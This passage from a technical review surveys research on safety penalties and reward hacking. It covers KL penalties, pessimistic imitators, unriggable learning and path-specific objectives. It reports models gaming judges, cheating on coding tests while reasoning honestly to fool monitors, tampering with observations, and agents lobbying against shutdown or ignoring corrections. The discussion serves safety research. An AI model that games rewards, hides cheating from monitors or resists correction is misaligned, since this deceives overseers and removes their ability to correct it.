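A frozen predictor also keeps its errors, so training can find and exploit them, as happened with the fixed scorer that rewarded Zhao and colleagues' model for adding a solved problem to its answers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report a more severe case in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on school maths, using a separate language model that was given the correct answers to score each response from 1 to 5. The models learned to get high scores by using excessive brackets and new HTML tags. The accuracy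 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, whereas training with a simple rule that checked the answer raised it to 72.9%. Using a separate judge with access to the correct answers did not prevent gaming by a model that could try thousands of answers.

Someone has to decide when to replace an outdated predictor, which gives the robot a new decision to influence. If the new version learns from the robot's own recordings, the robot can shape what it learns by keeping broken glass out of view. If people approve each version, the robot gains by influencing what they see.

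### Simpler beliefs as a yardstick

One idea from the debate on AUP is to measure impact against beliefs that are deliberately simpler than the agent's. Suppose AUP instead measured impact as a change in what the agent believes it could achieve. A robot that knows the combination of a safe would rate its ability to get the contents at 1 both before and after opening it, so the measured impact would be zero. An agent that plans perfectly never revises such estimates in a fully predictable world, and in a less predictable one its revisions average out to zero. It can therefore gain power according to plan without the gain showing up in the measure.

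A simpler predictor that lacks the combination might give the robot a 1% chance of getting into the safe. Opening it then registers as a change of 0.99, and the robot can't reduce that figure by learning more or by distorting its own model. But the simpler predictor also lacks the robot's knowledge of dangers. If the robot correctly predicts that turning a valve will flood the archive, but the simpler predictor puts the chance at 1%, a 10-point penalty for flooding adds only 0.1 points in advance. Designers could compute one penalty from the robot's beliefs and another from the simpler predictor, then apply the larger. The robot could never get its penalty below the simpler predictor's figure, but it would also be penalized for false alarms from either model.

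### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Language models provide most of the practical experience with fixed references. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy π₀ to the trained policy π:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ),

summed over every possible response x. Trainers subtract it from the reward with a weight β. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they usually estimate it from the text the model writes, by taking the log-probability of that text under the trained model and subtracting its log-probability under the reference. The reference is most often the model as it stood after learning to follow instructions, though it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

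Suppose the reference model gives an action a probability of 0.001. A policy that always takes the action has a divergence of ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 points of reward. Zhao and colleagues used β = 0.005 by default, which reduces the penalty to 0.035 points.

The best policy under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is its reward. With β = 0.1, if the unlikely action earns 0.5 points more than the alternatives, the policy takes it 13% of the time. This rises to 50% at 0.69 points more and 96% at 1 point more. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the penalty for unusual behaviour, unless the reference model gives that behaviour a probability of exactly zero.

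A KL penalty can help. In the experiment with the gullible judge, adding one raised the larger model's final accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. The tricks that fooled the judge were unlike anything the reference model would write, so they incurred a large penalty.

### When the reference is an imitator

A reference policy is normally a learned imitation of people whom the designers trust, and even a very good imitation can be unsafe as a reference. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from an asymmetry in the KL divergence. If a trusted person never takes some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001, KL(person ‖ imitator) is only 0.001 nats, which is excellent. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty and takes the action once in a thousand times, which makes KL(agent ‖ person) infinite.

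Their main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any such hypothesis, and any simple event that has never happened before, there is a second hypothesis in which the person behaves the same way until that event and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both make the same predictions about everything so far, so past data cannot distinguish them. The second program needs Δ extra bits to describe the reward, the event and a search for good plans. The imitator must therefore keep at least a 2^−Δ share of its belief on the reward-seeking versions.

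An agent that waits for the event and then follows the reward-seeking plan is penalized for this only once. The total penalty is at most about 0.69Δ nats, however long the agent runs. If the extra description took 30 bits, the maximum would be about 21 nats, which is 2.1 points of reward at β = 0.1. In exchange, the agent would get near-maximal reward for a lifetime. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

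Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. It penalises an action the reference would never take no more than a common one. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

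One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and a small classifier rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral was also the reference model for the teacher, and a hard limit kept the agent's total divergence from it within 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and the classifier scored the student's silence as neutral, at 0.5.

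Empty replies drew little penalty because the reference model's predictions depend on the conversation so far, and the agent had written half of it. As an invented example, suppose the reference gives an empty reply a probability of 1% at first, 30% after one empty reply, 80% after two and 98% from then on. The total penalty for twenty empty replies is then about 6.4 nats, compared with 92 if the probability had stayed at 1%. The agent changes the reference's predictions by writing part of its input, which is a form of observation tampering that works even when the reference's weights are frozen.

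Training made the conversations worse, and GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 (roughly e¹⁰) would stay silent after a remark like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from real human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the imitation. With the same total budget, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies, so Cohen and colleagues advise trainers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

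This is modest evidence for the theorem, because the agent's condescending silence was not catastrophic and the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues say both the model and the training were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The experiment does confirm that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern and stay there with little penalty.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person, takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose three models give the following probabilities.

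| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% | 30% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 20% | 7% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 20% |

An agent penalized for departing from the average can always take action C by accepting a penalty of 2.7 nats, but an agent penalized for departing from the pessimistic imitator can't take it at all. As long as the set contains the true model of the person, the pessimistic imitator's penalty is at least as strict as one based on the person directly. The imitator also becomes less likely to ask for help over time. However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with it.

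In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that rewards can cover new cases better than examples of behaviour can, since people would reward a cure for malaria even if finding it took steps no person would think of. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect their method to allow "decently" superhuman performance, but not the best possible.

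### Other ways around the penalty

A KL penalty may do little to stop a model from pursuing unusual aims in ordinary-looking text. One reply to the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggested that the KL term works mostly at the level of sentences, so a model could write fluent paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat. This was an opinion, but a later experiment is consistent with it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models on programming tasks with loopholes, such as making a program exit before the tests could fail. The prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most of the KL weights tested, which were 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

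With no penalty, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model tended to mention the loophole in its reasoning. With a penalty weight of 0.02, it more often used the loophole while its reasoning described an honest attempt, which would make the cheating harder to detect for a monitor that reads the reasoning. This is probably because the reference would rarely write an open plan to cheat, so the penalty falls more on admitting the cheating than on doing it. The penalty did have some benefit, since Golechha and colleagues saw more misaligned behaviour on other tests without it.

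Penalizing divergence from a fixed reference model still lets a policy exploit rare, extreme reward errors. Suppose a reward model has a flaw worth 10,000 points that the reference triggers once in 100 million answers. A policy that triggers it once in a thousand answers gains 10 points on average, for a divergence of about 0.01 nats. With a second flaw worth 100,000 points that the reference triggers once in 10 billion answers, the policy can gain the same 10 points for about 0.001 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that whenever rewards are heavy-tailed in this way, some policy earns arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little divergence, and may be no more useful than the reference.

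If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, the KL penalty works, and weakening it enough makes the model as good as one likes. The two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search looked for high-scoring inputs to one of them. Using the best one in one answer in a hundred would have raised a policy's reward by 0.03 points and its KL divergence by 13 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a different penalty, the Rényi divergence, rules out unlimited gains for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones. A bounded reward also rules them out. Belief-AUP lies between 0 and 1, but an indifference correction has no built-in limit.

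Small changes in behaviour can also add up. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe a simulated insulin controller whose reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. At each moment it gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy would, so the penalty on its actions stays small, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They propose using the χ² divergence to compare how often the two policies visit each state. If an agent spends 10% of its time in a state where the reference spends 0.1%, the KL divergence between their visits is 0.37 and the χ² divergence is 9.8.

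They also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the reward in use and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( measured gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

With r = 0.8, a measured gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

One of their tests directly involves observation tampering. In this version of the tomato-watering world, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) for this test and the insulin test.

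| Training | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy, no further training | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL on states and actions visited | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions visited | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward, no penalty | −43.4 | 8.54 |

A fixed reference policy can therefore keep an agent away from a misleading view, if the reference rarely visits it. The result is less reassuring in practice because Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the weight that gave the best true reward, and designers outside a simulation can't measure true reward. They also estimate visits with a second network that trains alongside the agent. If that network received only the robot's observations, a robot that could fake an ordinary view could also make the network's estimates wrong.

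### Refreshing the reference

In long training runs, the KL term grows until it outweighs the reward and learning stalls. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) avoids this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent snapshot of the model in training. This keeps the reference current but weakens the constraint. As Ackermann and colleagues point out, the best policy after i rounds is the same as the best policy under the original reference with the KL weight divided by i. In the earlier example, the best policy took the action that earned an extra 0.5 points 13% of the time. If that policy becomes the new reference, the new best policy takes the action 96% of the time. Any bad behavior the model has learned by then also becomes part of the reference.

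The evidence on quality is mixed. When Ackermann and colleagues trained four models to summarise posts, refreshing raised the share of summaries that a stronger reward model preferred to human-written ones, except for the largest Qwen model. The share rose from 62% to 78% for the smallest Pythia model. On general instructions, refreshing beat a fixed reference for one of three models and did slightly or clearly worse for the other two. Lowering the weight of a fixed penalty did not reproduce the gains in summarising, so the equivalence between ideal policies doesn't fully describe what happens in training.

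Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to flatness, meaning that the reward changes little when the model changes slightly. Rewards that collapse after a slight change are more likely to be errors, and long training between refreshes tends to avoid them. Penalising steepness directly worked better still, raising accuracy under the gullible judge to 67.8%. But they warn that this method could favour regions where the reward is flat but wrong. A covered camera might create such a region, because it shows an undamaged room whatever the robot does.

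### Ensembles, separate predictors and separate sensors

An ensemble of references could approximate the pessimistic imitator by allowing an action only to the extent that every member does. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction but did not test it. Where a catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the important hypotheses. Its members could also have the same gaps, as could the models used to compute a disagreement penalty.

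If the predictor is trained separately from the agent, the agent's updates can't alter it by accident. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate impact classifier on people's ratings once the agent has a world model, so that learning about impact doesn't disturb the world model. They did not test this, and they add that the agent may learn to manipulate the classifier. The experiment with the maths judge shows that this can happen.

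How the separate predictor behaves when it is unsure may matter more than whether it is separate. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with one trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary model led to reward hacking, while the policy trained on the pessimistic model did well even though it had moved far from the reference policy. A safety penalty would need the opposite bias, towards overestimating harm in unfamiliar situations, and would then penalize the agent in many that are harmless.

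None of these predictors helps if its inputs are false, which is the argument for giving it separate sensors. A moisture probe in the soil would not register the tomatoes as watered just because they look watered from inside the sprinkler. But the agent could tamper with the probe, and if it doesn't need the probe for its task, it can break the probe without performing any worse. Separate sensors are therefore most useful when the agent can't reach them and a missing signal raises the penalty.

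## Can the incentive to shift beliefs be removed?

Frozen predictors and separate sensors make it harder for the agent to change the inputs of a safety term. Designers can instead leave the inputs open to change and try to ensure that the agent gains nothing by changing them. Everitt and colleagues analysed several designs that do this for rewards, and all but one use at least one of two strategies. The first is to judge every future outcome by the present version of whatever the agent might alter, such as its predictive model. The second is to make the score depend on a hidden fact that the agent can investigate but not affect, such as what its user really wants.

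### Judging the future by the present model

Hibbard suggested that an agent's reward should depend on its belief state rather than directly on its observations. Observations then matter only because they tie the agent's beliefs to the world. In the gridworld where an agent can fill its view with fake diamonds, it can also clear them, so training a model to predict future observations encourages it to keep track of the real diamonds. If the agent walks to the goal area with a view full of fakes, it still believes the area is empty, and a reward function based on this belief gives no reward.

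The reward now depends on the predictive model, which tampering or ordinary training can change. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model may store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and a later model as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes the first number as the probability of state 1 would encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

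The agent's response depends on whether it plans for changes to its model. An agent that expects a later model to guide its later actions does best, by its present standards, if those actions still follow its present model. It may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve the model, according to Claim 8 of Everitt and colleagues. Such an agent has no reason to corrupt the model to escape a penalty, but it may resist retraining that would make the model more accurate. Other agents choose each action as if the present model would guide all their later actions. According to Claim 9, these agents have no instrumental goal to influence the model.

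Suppose the cleaning robot's penalty is 10 points multiplied by the probability it assigns to a broken vase, and its correct forecast for a risky route is 10%. It could edit its model to forecast 1%. If it scores its future with the edited model, it expects to lose 0.1 points instead of 1, so it gains 0.9 points by making the edit. If it scores its future with its present model, it expects to lose 1 point whether or not it makes the edit.

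Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A model that engineers inspect is not private. If they switch off any robot whose model forecasts a lot of damage, the robot gains by having a model that forecasts little. The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent can look for beliefs that it misinterprets. Everitt and colleagues argue that correct interpretation is possible in principle, because an agent that leaves its model alone keeps a stable relationship between the world and its beliefs. Their argument gives only modest assurance for a neural network whose belief state is a long list of unlabelled numbers.

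Claim 9 also leaves observations able to affect the score through the agent's beliefs, so the agent may still gain by avoiding evidence. For task rewards, Everitt and colleagues recommend rewarding the agent only when its beliefs make it clear that the task is complete, which gives it a reason to gather that evidence. The same principle would mean penalizing the agent unless it is sure that it did no harm. The robot that reversed into the side table is 10% sure that it broke the vase. When the 10-point penalty applied above a probability of 50%, the robot gained by switching off its microphone. If the penalty applies unless the probability is below 5%, the robot loses 10 points with the microphone off. With the microphone on, it hears silence in 87.5% of cases, which lowers the probability to about 2%. The expected penalty is then 1.25 points, so the robot has a reason to listen. But this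 rule still has a cut-off, so the robot also has a reason to choose tests that bring its belief just below 5%. It would also have to check everything it might have damaged.

### Riggable events and the wristband robot

Designers who want a term to depend on a hidden fact need to know which facts the agent can affect. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if its probability, given any history so far, is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and riggable otherwise. For a cleaning robot, tomorrow's weather is unriggable, but its own shutdown is usually riggable.

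A robot works at a concert venue where half the visitors are old enough to drink. It judges age by appearance and is right two thirds of the time. It can give a visitor a wristband, refuse one, or lose 1 point by asking for ID. People then check 1% of visitors, correct any mistakes and deduct 1 point from the robot for each. Later the same robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without one.

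If the robot gives wristbands only to visitors who look old enough, half of all visitors get one, and mistakes lower its score by an average of 1/300 of a point per visitor. Its average score is 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300. If it gives everyone a wristband, people catch it with one visitor in 200, and it sells a drink to all the others. Its average score is then 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100, almost twice as high. Its beliefs about the visitors' ages are the same under both policies.

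Armstrong and O'Rourke repair the reward by choosing a default policy of asking every visitor for ID. The reward for a drink then depends on whether the visitor would have had a wristband under that policy. Only visitors who are old enough would have had one, and the robot can't change anyone's age. The robot doesn't have to follow the default policy, and would earn an average of −1 if it did.

| What the robot does | Drinks reward tied to the wristband | Drinks reward tied to the default policy |
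|---|---|---|
| Gives wristbands and drinks to those who look old enough | 149/300 | 50/300 |
| Gives wristbands and drinks to everyone | 297/300 | 0 |

The robot rarely finds out a visitor's true age, so the repaired reward uses the robot's probability that the visitor is old enough, which makes it a belief-based term. The reward is unriggable because it is linear in belief and the robot is assumed to know the true model of its world. If the robot could edit its model so that every visitor seemed old enough, it would again expect a full point for every drink. When a term is tied to a hidden fact, the agent's estimate of that fact therefore needs protection too. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining the strategies in this way, by having the agent optimise the output that its current learning process would give.

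### Learning processes that the agent cannot influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from events to processes by which an agent learns what to value. Such a process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the reward function it should expect to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent can discover it but not alter it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not true.

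For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for winning at chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its reward, so that it is rewarded for losing. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey compared an unriggable process to a medical treatment with no average effect, which might still help some patients and harm others, and an uninfluenceable process to a treatment with no effect on anyone.

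Armstrong and colleagues show that a counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent is told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now, so it can write the reward itself. If the instruction refers instead to the reward that would have been in the envelope had the agent never been switched on, nothing the agent writes can change what it is supposed to maximise.

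An experiment tested this on a small grid where a robot asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. A banker earns 10 points for collecting money, a doctor earns 1 for collecting a stethoscope, and the robot loses 0.1 with every step. A standard agent gives the two careers equal weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it gets. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give, which is also treated as the correct answer for scoring.

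| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reward | Its correct score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
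| They agree, but either answer is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two rows, the agents learn in advance what the parents will say. The standard agent in the first row still walks to the mother, because its reward changes only when it hears her answer. In the second row it avoids asking, because the answer would remove the half weight it gives to the money. A badly shaped safety term creates the same incentive to stay ignorant. The third row is unriggable but not uninfluenceable, and the standard agent loses about half its correct score by choosing the more convenient parent.

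Armstrong and colleagues also prove that designers can redescribe any unriggable process as an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards. But the hidden fact in the new description may be one nobody had in mind. In the third row, if both parents would say banker, the "true" reward becomes one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. An unriggable term therefore may not measure anything its designers care about.

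### Leaving one path out of the objective

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) treat several of these designs as special cases of one method. They use the term "delicate state" for any part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, such as people's political beliefs. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate state. To calculate it, designers predict what the delicate state would be after some default action, and score the agent's actual action as if the delicate state had that value. Two designs that fit this method are judging the future by a present reward function, where the present version is the default, and the counterfactual learning process, where a policy gives the default.

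If a robot is penalized for broken vases, its designers could treat the camera's view as delicate. The robot would then score a plan that includes taping over the camera as if the camera stayed uncovered, so covering it would no longer reduce the penalty.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into the river. A standard agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the person's position is delicate, the agent scores the short way as if the person were still blocking it, and takes the long way. The agent still responds to real events, so if an accident puts the person in the river, it takes the short way.

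The method relies on the delicate state being stable, meaning that actions are unlikely to harm it unless the agent intends them to. Farquhar and colleagues compare it to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. A camera that is easily knocked out of line isn't stable. The robot would gain nothing by knocking it on purpose, but the penalty would give it no reason to avoid knocking it by accident.

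Designers also need a correct causal graph to decide which paths to remove. When the agent acts over more than one step, they generally can't measure path-specific effects by experiment, because no real run combines the agent's action with the delicate state that a different action would have produced. They need a simulator or further assumptions about how the world works. Farquhar and colleagues note that earlier proposals also depended on stability without acknowledging it.

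### Holtman's altered worlds

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates a car factory where an agent gains 2 points for every petrol car and 1 for every electric car. At the end of the sixth step, people press a button that changes the reward for petrol cars to −2, but the agent can give up a tenth of a step's production to lobby for a later press. Without a correction, the agent lobbies, and if it has enough influence, it delays the press for the whole 25-step run. An indifference correction stops the lobbying, even when the agent has enough influence to postpone the press indefinitely.

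Unlike most earlier analyses, the simulation treats the agent's reward function as part of the world, so the agent or anything else there can change it. The agent has an incentive to protect its correction but will give it up for a large enough reward. When a character called the Bribal Cat offers extra petrol cars in exchange for removing the correction, the agent refuses four cars and accepts six. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006.

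Holtman keeps the agent's forecasting machinery outside the simulated world, where nothing can alter it, and assumes the agent's forecasts are perfect and its sensors work. The results therefore show that the correction works when forecasts are accurate, but they don't test whether an agent would distort its forecasts.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) instead changes the world in which the agent plans. The agent learns a model of the real world, and its designers use that model to build a deliberately inaccurate planning world. The agent finds the best action there and performs it in the real world. In one design, the planning world leaves out the effect of the stop button, so the agent has no direct reason to guard the button.

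In another design, people can send the agent a new reward function through a terminal. If the agent scores its plans by the terminal's future signal, sending itself a reward of 10^10000 scores far higher than making 10 paperclips. Holtman's planning world scores the whole future by the terminal's current signal, which removes the advantage of sending a false one.

The main assumption, which Holtman calls reasonable learning, is that the learned model predicts the real world well enough for every situation and action, including those the agent has never tried. A good fit to past data isn't enough. For example, a lookup table could reproduce every past observation perfectly even though its output doesn't depend on the action the agent is considering.

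Indirect incentives also remain. An agent might plan to threaten people until they help it make paperclips, and it might predict that the threats will work better if it first blocks access to the stop button. The agent could also tamper with the sensor that counts its paperclips. Holtman proposes capping the reward and surrounding the sensor with alarms that trigger a penalty of 200 times the most that tampering could gain. Even with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms, the agent's expected penalty would be twice that maximum gain. But the agent calculates this penalty from its own forecasts, so the deterrent fails if the agent's model wrongly rules out detection. Holtman also lists stopping other agents that the agent has built as an unsolved problem.

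### What these designs give up

An agent that uses its current reward function to evaluate future outcomes can end up undoing its own work. Everitt and colleagues describe a gridworld in which the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks, and a user can correct it to favour diamonds. The agent might carry rocks to the goal area, receive the correction, and then remove the rocks to make room for diamonds. An agent that anticipates the correction prevents this waste by avoiding the user, which is worse because the mistake then goes uncorrected. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. If a safety term may contain mistakes, keeping it correctable is worth some wasted effort.

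Planning in a false world can be more dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that the wristband robot also assesses visitors honestly if it acts as if people will check everyone's ID. This false assumption is harmless because it only makes the robot more careful. But in Holtman's planning world, the terminal doesn't work, and the simulated people may attack the agent because they can't correct it. The agent could then prepare for a fight that is unnecessary in the real world, where the terminal works.

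Agents that use a counterfactual may also ignore genuine corrections. Suppose the cleaning robot is penalized for whatever damage its owner would have told it to avoid if it had stood still. After the robot starts work, the owner notices that its wheels scratch the floor and tells it to count scratches as damage. The robot ignores her, because if it had stood still, there would have been no scratches and she would have said nothing. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

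A learner that treats the user's wishes as a fixed hidden fact doesn't need a default policy. But its designers must specify how her words and actions relate to her wishes, because the agent never observes the wishes and can't learn the relationship from data. If they get this wrong, the agent may treat a valid correction as uninformative. It may also have a strong enough incentive to gather information that it interrogates her. Everitt and colleagues suggest that such an agent should ignore possible future changes to its learning process, so that it has no incentive to prevent them. If the process goes wrong, people can then replace it with one that always returns the current reward function.

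Ignoring corrections is probably the most serious of these drawbacks, because people then can't fix the others. A mistaken causal graph or default policy does much less harm if the agent lets people change it.

### From planning to training

Claims 8 and 9 concern planned gaming, but training can still select for gaming if the trainers calculate the penalty with a model the agent's behaviour has changed. Designers therefore have to protect both the model the agent plans with and the model that computes the training score. The learning algorithm also matters, as Everitt and colleagues note that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes to the agent, while some versions of Sarsa may naturally take them into account.

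An unriggable term should hold up better under training, because unriggability depends on each policy's average score, not on how the agent plans. For example, if a penalty is proportional to the probability the robot assigns to a broken vase, training shouldn't systematically favour muting the microphone, as long as the predictor is fixed and well calibrated. Armstrong and colleagues' robots learned by trial and error, and the counterfactual reward prevented all three kinds of misbehaviour. But the experimenters had programmed how each answer changed the robot's beliefs, so training couldn't distort that step.

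Farquhar and colleagues provide evidence that removing a path can also counteract selection. In their simulated recommendation service, users became more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, an algorithm replaced the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best. Recommenders that made their users' tastes more predictable scored better, so the copying favoured them even though none of them planned to influence users. Farquhar and colleagues then scored each recommender as if its users' preferences had stayed the same or had developed without its influence. Preferences drifted less, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. But the drift didn't stop, and even random recommendations caused some, because the users' preferences weren't stable.

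More recent methods, such as Hudson's corrigibility transformation and *MONA* (2025), change what training rewards. MONA combines training on immediate reward with an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. An agent trained this way gets no credit for the first step of a long scheme just because the scheme later succeeds, so it has no reason to learn strategies that the overseer can't follow. The method still allows single-step reward hacking, on the grounds that this is easier to address. This makes it less helpful for a belief-based penalty, which the agent may be able to lower in one step by switching off a microphone.

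*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) extends value learning to cover changes to the agent itself. An agent that judges such changes by its current values could reject an update that would teach it to exploit a broken sensor. Like the agent in Claim 8, it could also reject an update that people meant as a correction.
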